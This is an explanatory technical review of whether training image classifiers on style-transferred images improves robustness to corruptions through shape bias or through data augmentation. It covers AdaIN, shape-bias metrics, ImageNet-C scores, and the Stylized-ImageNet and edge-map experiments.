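# Why training on style-randomized images improves robustness to image corruptions: shape bias or data augmentation

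## Stylized images, shape bias and corruption benchmarks

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "teapot". For years the standard design was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which runs an image through many layers of small learned filters. The standard training set was ImageNet (IN), a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks classify clean photographs well but make many more errors when a photograph is noisy, blurred or streaked with snow.

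Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and keeping its label. Training on SIN together with the original photographs reduced errors on corrupted images. Training on SIN also made a network classify objects more by shape and less by texture, and Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to this shift. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, argued instead that the stylized images improve robustness by acting as a strong form of data augmentation, and that the shift towards shape is a by-product.

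### How style transfer alters a training image

Data augmentation means enlarging a training set by altering its images, commonly by cropping or mirroring them, in ways that leave the correct label unchanged. A mirrored teapot is still a teapot, so a network trained to label both versions correctly cannot rely on which way the spout points.

Style transfer is a more drastic alteration. It combines a content image and a style image into a picture with the layout of the first and the colours, brushwork and surface patterns of the second. *Style Augmentation* (2018) used randomized style transfer simply as augmentation, to train models to cope better with kinds of image absent from the training set.

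For Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues used a method called adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN, which comes from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. Both pictures first go through the early layers of a CNN that someone has already trained to classify photographs. Each filter in those layers produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each position. AdaIN then adjusts the content image's maps one filter at a time:

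$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\left(\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)+\mu(y)$$

Here *x* is the content image's map for one filter, *y* is the style image's map for the same filter, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in a map. The bracket normalizes the content map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rest of the formula gives it the style map's standard deviation and mean. A second network, the decoder, then turns the adjusted maps back into an image.

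Suppose a filter's responses to the photograph have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and its responses to the painting have mean 5 and standard deviation 3. A response of 4 in the photograph becomes 5 + 3 × 2 = 11, and a response of 1 becomes 2. The overall level and spread change, but the layout survives because every position gets the same rescaling, so strong spots stay strong and weak ones stay weak. Huang and Belongie explain that if the filter detects a certain brushstroke, the output will contain about as much of that brushstroke as the painting did, arranged according to the photograph.

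A stylization coefficient α controls how far the process goes. Write *f* for the early layers, *g* for the decoder, *c* for the content image and *s* for the style image:

$$T(c,s,\alpha)=g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(c)+\alpha\,\text{AdaIN}(f(c),f(s))\big)$$

At α = 0 the decoder approximately reproduces the original photograph, and at α = 1 it produces the most heavily stylized version. Geirhos and colleagues used α = 1.

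Geirhos and colleagues chose AdaIN partly for its speed. The older method of Gatys and colleagues adjusts the pixels of each picture over many rounds. In Huang and Belongie's timings, it took about 14 seconds for a small image, while AdaIN took about 0.02 seconds. The older method was therefore too slow to stylize all of ImageNet, but Geirhos and colleagues used it for their test images so that a network trained on AdaIN pictures would not be tested on images made with the same technique.

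Full stylization makes an object's own texture nearly useless for predicting its label. It also greatly widens the range of colours, contrasts and patterns that appear with each label. The dispute is about which of these effects makes the network robust.

### Measuring reliance on shape

Geirhos and colleagues define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. They define texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, roughly one in which any patch resembles any other. Fur is a texture by this definition, and so is a crowd of bottles, although a single bottle is not. Mummadi and colleagues build on these definitions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) uses slightly different ones. It distinguishes global shape (the outline) from local shape (the form of parts), and it counts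 fine surface detail as texture alongside repeating patterns. The distinction between global and local shape matters because the two common tests treat them differently.

The better-known test uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures from 16 everyday categories, and they kept only pictures that four standard networks classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 composites by style transfer, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. For scoring they left out the 80 composites in which both categories were the same. A network's answer can match the shape, match the texture, or match neither. With *n*ₛ shape answers and *n*ₜ texture answers, the shape bias is

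$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Human observers scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, scored 22.1% after ordinary ImageNet training.

This ratio excludes answers that match neither class, which can make it misleading. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers. It has the same shape bias as a network with 80% and 20%, although the second recognizes ten times as many shapes. The ratio can also rise because texture answers become rarer, even if the network gets no better at recognizing shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues also doubt that many of the composites show either cue clearly.

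Mummadi and colleagues report a different figure, a shape-decision count: the number of cue-conflict images that a network assigns to their shape class, whatever it does with the others. The count and the ratio can rank two networks in opposite orders. Here is an invented case with 100 images:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 68 | 94% |
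| B | 50 | 25 | 25 | 67% |

Network A has the higher shape bias, and network B gives more shape answers. A almost never answers with the texture, but it also misses most of the shapes. This happens with real networks too. On 100 images, Mummadi and colleagues counted 34 shape answers and 2 texture answers for a network with stylized training, against 46 and 15 for one trained with edge maps (line drawings extracted from the photographs). The edge-map network gave more shape answers but had a lower shape bias, 75% against 94%. Any claim that one training method gives "more shape bias" than another therefore has to specify the measure.

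The patch-shuffle test destroys shape and leaves texture mostly in place. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Defective Convolutional Networks*, cut each image into a grid of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 pieces and rearranged the pieces at random. They scored only images that all the compared networks had classified correctly when intact, so every network started from 100%. A large drop in accuracy indicates that a network depended on the global arrangement of parts. They tested a CNN with some neurons permanently switched off, a design meant to discourage the use of texture. Its accuracy fell to 96% on the 2 × 2 grid, 57% on 4 × 4 and 9% on 8 × 8, lower than an ordinary CNN's at every grid size.

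This test also has weaknesses. A part that fits inside one piece keeps its local shape, so coarser grids are a weak test of whether a network uses ears or wheels. The finest grid can remove too much information. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gave this as the reason all its models scored about the same on 8 × 8 shuffles. According to *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025), shuffled images are almost trivial for some network designs and very hard for others, so the test is safer for comparing two training methods on one design than for comparing designs. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) treats the shuffle and cue-conflict tests as complementary, not interchangeable. That seems right, since the cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when both are present, and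 the shuffle test measures how accurately it classifies images once one of them is gone.

### Measuring robustness to corruption

The usual benchmark for robustness is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 simulated corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
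- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 degraded versions. None is designed to fool a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were absent from its training data.

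Their summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). Let *E*₍s,c₎ be the network's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*. For each corruption, the five error rates are summed and the total divided by the same total for AlexNet, an early CNN that serves as the yardstick. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

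If there were only two corruptions, and a model's average errors on them were 60% and 45% while AlexNet's were 80% and 90%, the ratios would be 75% and 50%. The mCE is the mean of these ratios, 62.5%.

Lower scores are better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Because the error on each corruption is divided by AlexNet's, a point of error affects the score more on a mild corruption, where AlexNet makes few errors, than on a severe one.

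Mummadi and colleagues instead use mean corruption accuracy (mCA), where higher is better. This is plain accuracy averaged over the same corruptions and severities, without normalizing by a reference model. Most of their experiments involve only 20 ImageNet classes, and choosing among 20 classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, so their mCA figures cannot be compared with mCE figures from the full benchmark. Even two mCE figures may not be exactly comparable, since *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that different groups have used slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines.

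Both scores depend on ordinary accuracy as well as robustness. A network that misclassifies a clean photograph will usually misclassify the noisy copy too, so poor accuracy on clean images reduces accuracy on corrupted ones even if the corruption does little harm. If one network's accuracy falls from 90% on clean images to 60% on corrupted ones, and another's falls from 70% to 55%, the first is more accurate under corruption but loses twice as many points.

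Hendrycks and Dietterich address this with a relative mCE, which compares the rise in error from clean to corrupted images with AlexNet's rise. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, and they concluded that better accuracy explains most of the apparent progress in robustness between the two. However, a network that guesses at random would score well on this measure, because corruption doesn't raise its error. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) offers a different correction. It uses a large set of standard models to estimate the accuracy on altered images that usually accompanies a given clean accuracy, and counts only the excess over that estimate as effective robustness. Results for stylized training need some such correction, because a network trained only on stylized images is much less accurate on ordinary photographs.

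### Two causal explanations

According to the shape explanation, stylized training makes a network rely on shape, and this reliance makes it robust to corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues give a plausible reason why relying on shape would help, which is that noise, rain and snow easily distort local textures while an object's shape stays relatively stable.

According to the augmentation explanation, stylized training makes the network robust by varying the appearance of the training images. In this explanation, the training also raises shape bias, but that increase does not contribute to robustness. Mummadi and colleagues hypothesize that the altered images should be diverse and still stay close to natural ones. Their explanation is less specific than the shape bias explanation, because it identifies what in the training produces robustness but not which features the network ends up using.

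Under either explanation, shape bias and robustness would rise together with stylized training, as originally observed, so repeating that comparison on more networks cannot show which is right. Part of the gain could also come from shape bias and the rest from the variety of the training images. The useful question would then be how large each part is. Three kinds of experiment can help answer this.

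One test is to raise shape bias without varied styles, for example by training on images stripped of texture. Robustness should rise if the shape explanation is right, but rise little or not at all if the augmentation explanation is right. If both contribute, the gain should be smaller than the gain from stylized training. If robustness does not rise, the shape explanation could still be defended on the grounds that the network learned the wrong kind of shape, or that the unnatural training images did other damage. That defense is weaker when clean accuracy has held up and both shape tests show a change.

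The reverse experiment varies the style of the training images, or their appearance more generally, while keeping shape bias constant. The augmentation explanation predicts a gain in robustness, while the shape explanation predicts none. A gain would prove that robustness does not require added shape bias, but not that stylized training works the same way, since two methods can improve robustness for different reasons. A gain is also weaker evidence if the new training images resemble the test corruptions, because a network trained on one kind of noise may do well on another for reasons largely unrelated to style.

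The third experiment keeps the stylized images, and therefore their variety, but changes what the network learns from them, for instance by changing their labels. This makes it the closest to the original case. If the new labels make the network rely less on shape, the shape explanation predicts that robustness will fall along with shape bias, while the augmentation explanation, at its simplest, predicts that robustness will stay. However, augmentation ordinarily works by attaching one label to many appearances, and a label that follows the texture trains the network to use the very thing that stylization was supposed to make irrelevant. A moderate loss of robustness under such labels would therefore fit both explanations. If robustness persisted, that would be hard to reconcile with the shape explanation.

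## The 2018 Stylized-ImageNet experiment

Geirhos and colleagues posted their paper in November 2018 and presented it in 2019 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Brendel and Bethge had found that networks restricted to small patches of a photograph could still classify ImageNet with high accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that if fur is enough to identify a cat, ordinary training does little to make a network learn the cat's outline. They therefore removed the informative textures from the training images and checked whether the same kind of network would learn shape instead.

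### Dataset and training schemes

The styles came from Painter by Numbers, a Kaggle dataset of 79,434 paintings. Geirhos and colleagues stylized each photograph in ImageNet's training and validation sets only once, so a network receives it in the same style on every pass through the data. Two photographs of teapots will almost always have different styles, and the same painting can supply the style for a teapot and a goldfish, so style does not help predict the label.

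They compared four versions of ResNet-50:

- IN: the publicly available network trained on ordinary ImageNet, without changes
- SIN: 60 epochs (passes through the training set) on stylized images alone
- SIN+IN: 45 epochs on stylized and ordinary images pooled into one set of twice the size
- SIN+IN, fine-tuned: the SIN+IN network after another 60 epochs on ordinary images only, which Geirhos and colleagues named Shape-ResNet

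All three networks with stylized training started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this gave better results than starting from scratch. The SIN network had therefore already learned from ordinary photographs, and all three had more training in total than the IN network. Geirhos and colleagues report no control network with the same amount of extra training on photographs, so longer training could explain part of any gain.

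### Local texture no longer solves the task

Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to check that stylization had removed the useful local cues. Brendel and Bethge had made these networks by modifying ResNet-50 so that each feature depends on a square window only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet can add up evidence from many windows, but it cannot use their arrangement. The scores below are top-5 accuracies, the percentage of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked answers.

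| Network | Trained and tested on IN | Trained on IN, tested on SIN | Trained and tested on SIN | Trained on SIN, tested on IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

A network limited to 9-pixel windows can reach 70.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% on the stylized version. An unrestricted ResNet-50 drops only from 92.9% to 79.0%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that stylized images force a network to combine information from distant parts of the picture.

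That claim is right about the finest texture but overstates the importance of global shape. The BagNet with 33-pixel windows still scores 48.9% on stylized images, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Each window spans about a seventh of the image's width, which is enough to hold an eye or part of a wheel. Stylized training therefore makes fine texture a poor guide to the class but leaves local shape quite useful.

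The IN network scores only 16.4% on stylized images, while the SIN network scores 82.6% on ordinary photographs, higher than on the stylized images it was trained to classify. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape-based features carry over well to natural images. The SIN network's earlier training on photographs may have raised its score on them, which weakens that inference somewhat.

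### The rise in shape bias and the distortion tests

On cue-conflict images, shape bias rose from 22% for the IN network to 81% for the SIN network, which was close to the human figure in many categories. AlexNet and VGG-16, another early CNN, also shifted towards shape after training on SIN. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues made conflicting images without style transfer by filling one object's silhouette with another's texture. They found these images harder to interpret, but the SIN network again gave more shape answers than the IN network.

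They then compared the SIN and IN networks on photographs from 16 everyday categories, distorted in several ways and to increasing degrees. The distortions were:

- uniform noise and phase noise (random shifts in the waves that make up an image)
- changes of contrast
- high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail, and low-pass filtering, which blurs
- three kinds of eidolon distortion, which displace small parts of the picture

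The SIN network was a few percentage points less accurate than the IN network on undistorted photographs, and it also did worse on blurred ones. It was more accurate under every other distortion, where it approached the accuracy of human observers.

Neither network had trained on any of these distortions. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that training on one distortion generally does not protect a network against others, so a gain across so many distortions seemed to need a general cause. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gain to reliance on shape, which distortions damage less than texture, and suggested that human vision is robust for the same reason. The second half of the paper's title states the causal claim: "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness".

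The argument is reasonable, and a broad gain from training on paintings needs an explanation. But the distortion tests compare only two networks, which differ in both shape bias and training images. The paper's appendix tests a wider set of networks on ImageNet-C, and those results are more informative.

### ImageNet-C, corruption by corruption

Dan Hendrycks, a co-creator of ImageNet-C, supplied the benchmark results for all four networks. Each figure in the table is an error relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

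| Corruption | IN | SIN | SIN+IN | SIN+IN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| Shot noise | 81.6 | 73.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Impulse noise | 82.6 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 77.5 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| Glass blur | 88.6 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 86.0 |
| Motion blur | 78.0 | 79.7 | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Snow | 77.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
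| Frost | 74.8 | 74.4 | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| Contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8 | 81.1 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Pixelation | 76.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 75.0 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 73.2 |
| **mCE** | **76.7** | **77.3** | **69.3** | **73.8** |

The paper's two headline results, the large rise in shape bias and the large fall in mCE, come from different networks. In the main text, Geirhos and colleagues cite the SIN+IN network's mCE of 69.3, against 76.7 for the IN network, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. The SIN+IN network is slightly worse on the other two, zoom blur and brightness. The shape bias of 81% belongs to the SIN network, whose mCE of 77.3 is slightly worse than the IN network's.

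The SIN network does worse than the IN network on average, although it does better on ten corruptions, including the three kinds of noise (by 8 to 11 points), contrast (8) and snow (6). It does much worse on defocus blur (by 14 points), zoom blur (11), JPEG compression (12.5) and brightness (22), and slightly worse on motion blur.

The argument that corruptions damage texture more than shape fits the noise and snow results well, but it fits other results less well. Frost and fog also obscure surface detail, but the SIN network's advantage on them is half a point or less. A change of brightness preserves an object's shape as well as any other corruption on the list, yet the most shape-biased network falls furthest behind on it.

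### The confound of clean accuracy

The SIN network's loss on brightness is probably due mostly to its lower accuracy on clean photographs. Trained on stylized images alone, it had a top-1 accuracy (the percentage of images for which its first answer is correct) of 60.2% on clean ImageNet photographs, against 76.1% for the IN network. A brightened photograph is still fairly easy to recognize, so the score on this corruption mainly reflects how well a network classifies photographs in general. In support of this, the four networks rank in the same order on brightness as on clean accuracy, with the fine-tuned network first, followed by the IN, SIN+IN and SIN networks.

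*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) notes that clean accuracy strongly influences ImageNet-C results and could be seen as an upper bound on them. By that reasoning, the SIN network could not be expected to exceed about 60% on corrupted images, however well it coped with the corruptions. This also helps explain why it looked so much better in the distortion tests, which used only 16 broad categories. With so few categories, its accuracy on clean images was only a few points lower, instead of 16 points lower.

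Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, retested the same four networks with a single image-processing pipeline. They averaged accuracy over 19 corruptions, the 15 in the standard benchmark and four extra ones. The IN network scored 41.1%, 35 points below its clean accuracy, while the SIN network scored 39.8%, only 20 points below its clean accuracy.

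A smaller drop can simply mean that a network had less accuracy to lose, so it helps to compare the SIN network with another network of low clean accuracy. Another ResNet-50 in Gavrikov and Keuper's study, trained mostly without labels by a method called MoCo v3, scored 68.9% on clean images and 37.8% on corrupted ones. The SIN network was almost 9 points less accurate on clean images but 2 points more accurate on corrupted ones. It is therefore likely more robust than its clean accuracy would predict, even though its mCE shows no gain.

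*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* sets two requirements for a training method. It must produce positive effective robustness, and it must raise the network's accuracy on the altered images. The SIN network probably meets the first requirement and fails the second. SIN+IN training comfortably meets the second, with 46.9% accuracy on corrupted images compared with 41.1% for the IN network. Clean accuracy cannot explain this gain, because it is slightly lower for the SIN+IN network than for the IN network.

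The SIN network's poor mCE is therefore weak evidence against the shape explanation. But the paper's table gives that explanation little support either, because the most shape-biased network's robustness is the hardest to separate from the effect of its low accuracy.

### Why blur is different

Accuracy on clean images cannot fully explain the failure on blur. The SIN network also did worse than the IN network on blurred images in the distortion tests, where the two had nearly equal accuracy on clean images and the SIN network did better on almost every other distortion. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an excess of high-frequency signals (fine detail such as brushwork and crisp lines) and that the SIN network came to rely on sharp edges, which blur removes along with the fine detail.

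Gavrikov and Keuper provide some support for this. They blurred the test photographs to varying degrees by keeping only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of frequencies, then divided each network's accuracy on these images by its clean accuracy. The average ratio was 0.63 for the IN network and 0.56 for the SIN network. Dividing by clean accuracy removes most of the SIN network's handicap, so the remaining gap suggests a real weakness on images without fine detail. The gap is modest, though, and the suggestion about paintings remains untested. Stylizing ImageNet with blurred paintings could test it.

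If the explanation is correct, it complicates the original argument. Blur preserves an object's coarse outline, and a person can usually recognize a blurred teapot by its silhouette. A network that relied on outlines in the same way should not have done worse than one that relied on texture. The SIN network seems to detect shape through sharp contours, which only some corruptions destroy. If so, whether shape stays stable depends on the corruption and on which visual signals the network uses to detect it.

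The explanation also relies on the appearance of the training images, as the augmentation explanation does. If the fine detail in paintings can make a network worse on blur, it could also make the network better on noise, because brushwork unrelated to the label would train the network to disregard fine-grained disturbances such as noise. This is conjecture, but it would account for both the SIN network's gains on noise and its losses on blur, while the argument from stable shapes accounts only for the gains.

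Putting ordinary photographs back into the training set reversed most of the increase in error. The error on defocus blur fell from 88.8 for the SIN network to 69.6 for the SIN+IN network, below the IN network's 74.7. On zoom blur it fell from 90.9 to 80.5, about the IN network's level.

### Shape bias after mixed training and fine-tuning

The paper reports a shape bias for the SIN network but not for the SIN+IN network or Shape-ResNet. Gavrikov and Keuper measured all of them and found a shape bias of about a third for the SIN+IN network and about a fifth for Shape-ResNet, which is practically the same as the IN network's.

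| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy on stylized images (16 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 37.1% |
| SIN | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 90.9% |
| SIN+IN | about a third | 74.6% | 46.9% | 91.0% |
| SIN+IN, fine-tuned | about a fifth | 76.7% | 43.6% | 45.0% |

Shape-ResNet is the hardest case for the shape explanation. Its shape bias is no higher than the IN network's, but its mCE is 2.9 points lower, and it does better on every corruption except fog, where the two are within 0.1 of each other. Some robustness from stylized training evidently remained after fine-tuning had undone the shift towards shape. The gain is small and comes from a single network that had much more training than the IN network, so it is weak evidence on its own. Shape-ResNet's slightly higher clean accuracy may also account for some of the gain.

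The difference between the SIN and SIN+IN networks is much larger. Adding photographs more than halved the shape bias, but the SIN+IN network has lower error on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of noise. The SIN network is ahead only on contrast. The SIN+IN network also has higher clean accuracy, so part of its lead is just better classification in general. To allow for this, we can compare the fraction of its clean accuracy that each network keeps under corruption. The SIN network keeps 66%, the SIN+IN network 63%, Shape-ResNet 57% and the IN network 54%. The SIN+IN network thus keeps nearly as much as the SIN network with less than half the shape bias. It also keeps clearly more than the IN network, though its shape bias is only moderately higher.

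The results for object detection, where a network must find objects and draw boxes around them, follow a similar pattern. Geirhos and colleagues expected shape-based features to help because the boxes follow an object's outline. They built a detector on each network and measured its mean average precision (higher is better) on Pascal VOC, a standard benchmark. The detector built on the SIN network scored 70.6, no better than the 70.7 for the IN network, while SIN+IN training raised the score to 74.0 and fine-tuning raised it to 75.1. With the larger ResNet-152, SIN training alone lowered the score from 76.9 to 75.0, and the fine-tuned network again scored highest, at 78.3. In discussing Shape-ResNet's higher clean accuracy, Geirhos and colleagues remarked that SIN may be a useful form of data augmentation.

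The shape explanation remains plausible if robustness depends less on which cue a network prefers than on whether it can use shape once texture has become unreliable. The accuracies on stylized images, in the last column of the table, come closer to measuring this ability. The SIN+IN network classifies stylized images as well as the SIN network does, even though it usually follows texture when the two cues conflict. Having both cues available could be why it is the most accurate of the four networks on corrupted photographs. Shape-ResNet is only 8 points better than the IN network on stylized images, which would fit its small gain in robustness.

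This version of the shape explanation is more plausible than the original, but it no longer includes the claim that a higher shape bias makes networks robust. It is also hard to test with these four networks. Accuracy on stylized images depends on training with such images as well as on the ability to recognize shapes, so the networks trained on them most recently would do well under either explanation. A better test would train a network to recognize shapes without showing it any paintings, which Mummadi and colleagues attempted with edge maps.

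## Training on edge maps instead of stylized images

Mummadi and colleagues tried to raise a network's shape bias without showing it varied styles. They used edge maps, which are line drawings that keep a photograph's contours but remove its colour, shading and surface texture, so a network can classify them only by contours. If shape bias explains the gain in robustness from stylized images, training on edge maps should also improve robustness.

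Mummadi and colleagues (ICLR 2021) found that a network trained with edge maps gave about four times as many shape answers on cue-conflict images as a network trained on photographs alone, but was slightly less accurate on corrupted images. They also mixed edges, styles and photographs in other ways, and found that robustness correlated with the use of styles rather than with the number of shape answers. Their study is the most direct test of the shape explanation, although its figures support some of its conclusions better than others.

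### Dataset and types of training image

Mummadi and colleagues ran their experiments on 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, including tabby cat, African elephant, teapot and pretzel. They had 25,784 training images and 1,000 validation images. The small dataset made many training runs practical. Their main network was ResNet-18, which has fewer layers than ResNet-50.

They detected edges with RCF (richer convolutional features), a CNN built for this task. It outputs a greyscale image in which each pixel's value indicates the strength of an edge. To make the final edge map, they set each pixel to one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below the middle of the scale.

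They compared these types of training image:

- E: edge maps
- SE: edge maps repainted in the style of paintings, which gives them varied colours and patterns but none of the photograph's own texture
- SIN: photographs repainted in the style of paintings, as in Stylized-ImageNet
- E-SIN: edge maps first, then stylized photographs
- I-SIN: photographs repainted in the style of other photographs from the same 20 classes (I-SE is the equivalent for edge maps)
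- SE+IN: a stylized edge map and the original photograph, blended pixel by pixel in equal parts

Each network is named after its training images, but every network also trained on ordinary photographs at some point. The SIN network in this study is therefore closer to the SIN+IN network of the 2018 experiment than to the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized images alone.

### Two-stage training and style randomization

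Mummadi and colleagues trained the baseline network, IN, on photographs for 100 epochs. They trained each of the others in two stages, usually with 75 epochs on only its own type of image and then 75 on equal numbers of those images and ordinary photographs. For E-SIN, the first stage used edge maps and the second used a mixture of stylized and ordinary photographs. In the second stage, they froze the first convolutional layer and the learned parameters of the first normalization layer because they had observed that this preserved more of the shape bias.

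Edge maps are so unlike photographs that learning both at once reduced accuracy on photographs. The second stage therefore gave the loss on edge maps (the measure of error that training reduces) a weight of only 0.01:

$$L=L_{\text{photographs}}+0.01\,L_{\text{edge maps}}$$

A larger weight preserved more shape bias but reduced clean accuracy, and a smaller one lost shape bias. The same weight applied to stylized edge maps, but stylized photographs had full weight. The E network therefore learned almost entirely from photographs in the second stage.

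With these settings, all the ResNet-18 networks classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly. This removes the main problem with the 2018 results, in which the most shape-biased network was also much less accurate on clean images.

Photographs still contain informative textures, and the networks tended to pick them up in the second stage. To discourage this, Mummadi and colleagues added style randomization, which changes the style of an image inside the network and leaves its pixels alone. It turns a feature map *x*, with mean μ(*x*) and standard deviation σ(*x*), into

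$$\text{SR}(x)=m+s\cdot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)},\qquad s\sim\text{Uniform}(0.1,1),\quad m\sim\text{Uniform}(-1,1)$$

This is the AdaIN formula with random numbers in place of a painting's statistics. Suppose a feature map has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the randomly drawn new mean and standard deviation are −0.3 and 0.5. A response of 4 becomes −0.3 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.7, and a response of 1 becomes −0.8. The network applies this operation before each of its four groups of layers, and only when the input is an ordinary photograph.

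Style randomization made the IN network considerably less dependent on texture. Its accuracy on 4 × 4 patch shuffles fell from 67% to 42%. Out of 400 cue-conflict images, it classified 86 by shape, up from 63, and the E network classified 193 by shape, up from 155. Style blending, an earlier method that mixes the statistics of different training images, had a weaker effect on both networks.

### Shape answers and corruption accuracy

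Only 400 of the 1,280 cue-conflict images have a shape from the 20 classes, and only 100 of those also have a texture from these classes. The table uses those 100. Mummadi and colleagues report the shape answers, the texture answers and the mean corruption accuracy (mCA). The other two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | mCA |
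|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN | 11 | 39 | 50 | 22% | 64.69 |
| SIN | 34 | 2 | 64 | 94% | 77.64 |
| E | 46 | 15 | 39 | 75% | 62.01 |
| SE | 55 | 6 | 39 | 90% | 71.81 |
| E-SIN | 62 | 5 | 33 | 93% | 71.55 |
| SE+IN | 22 | 13 | 65 | 63% | 78.96 |

Mummadi and colleagues argue that if shape bias caused robustness, mCA would rise and fall with the number of shape answers, and it does not. The E network gives more shape answers than the SIN network, but its mCA is almost 16 points lower, and lower even than the IN network's. The SE and E-SIN networks give more shape answers than E, but their mCA is still about 6 points below SIN's. The SE+IN network has the highest mCA, but it gives fewer shape answers than any network except IN.

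Whether training used style transfer predicts the mCA much better. The four networks trained on stylized images of some kind all score above 71, and the other two score below 65. Mummadi and colleagues conclude from this that stylization works as augmentation, and they hypothesize that the altered images should stay close to natural ones. Of the six types of training image, SIN and SE+IN combine natural content with varied styles, and they produce the two most robust networks.

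The patch-shuffle test supports their ranking by shape. On the 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was 42% for IN with style randomization, 36% for SIN, 28% for E, 29% for SE and 24% for E-SIN. But cutting a photograph into patches also creates straight borders, which a network trained on line drawings might be especially prone to treat as contours. Some of the drop in the edge-trained networks may therefore come from these borders rather than from greater reliance on global shape.

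### The ranking by shape-bias ratio

On the shape-bias ratio the order changes: SIN comes first, E-SIN and SE follow closely, and E is well behind.

This weakens the argument that E, SE and E-SIN are more shape-biased than SIN and yet less robust. They are more shape-biased by the number of shape answers and by the patch-shuffle test, but SIN has the highest ratio of the four, as the shape explanation would predict for the most robust network. Over all six networks, the correlation with mCA is about zero for the number of shape answers and about 0.4 for the ratio. Six networks are far too few for either figure to mean much, but the finding of no clear correlation depends partly on how shape bias is measured.

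Two other comparisons hold on either measure of shape bias. From IN to E, shape answers rise from 11 to 46 and the ratio rises from 22% to 75%, but mCA falls by almost 3 points. This result is the hardest to explain by shape bias, because clean accuracy was practically the same. The SE+IN network has fewer shape answers and a lower ratio than E or SIN, but its mCA is 17 points higher than E's and about a point higher than SIN's.

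The SE+IN network is less shape-biased than SIN but still much more shape-biased than IN, at 63% against 22%. The second comparison therefore leaves open the possibility that a moderate increase in shape bias could be enough for robustness, with any further increase adding nothing. The E network is evidence against this possibility too, because it had at least as much shape bias as SE+IN and gained no robustness.

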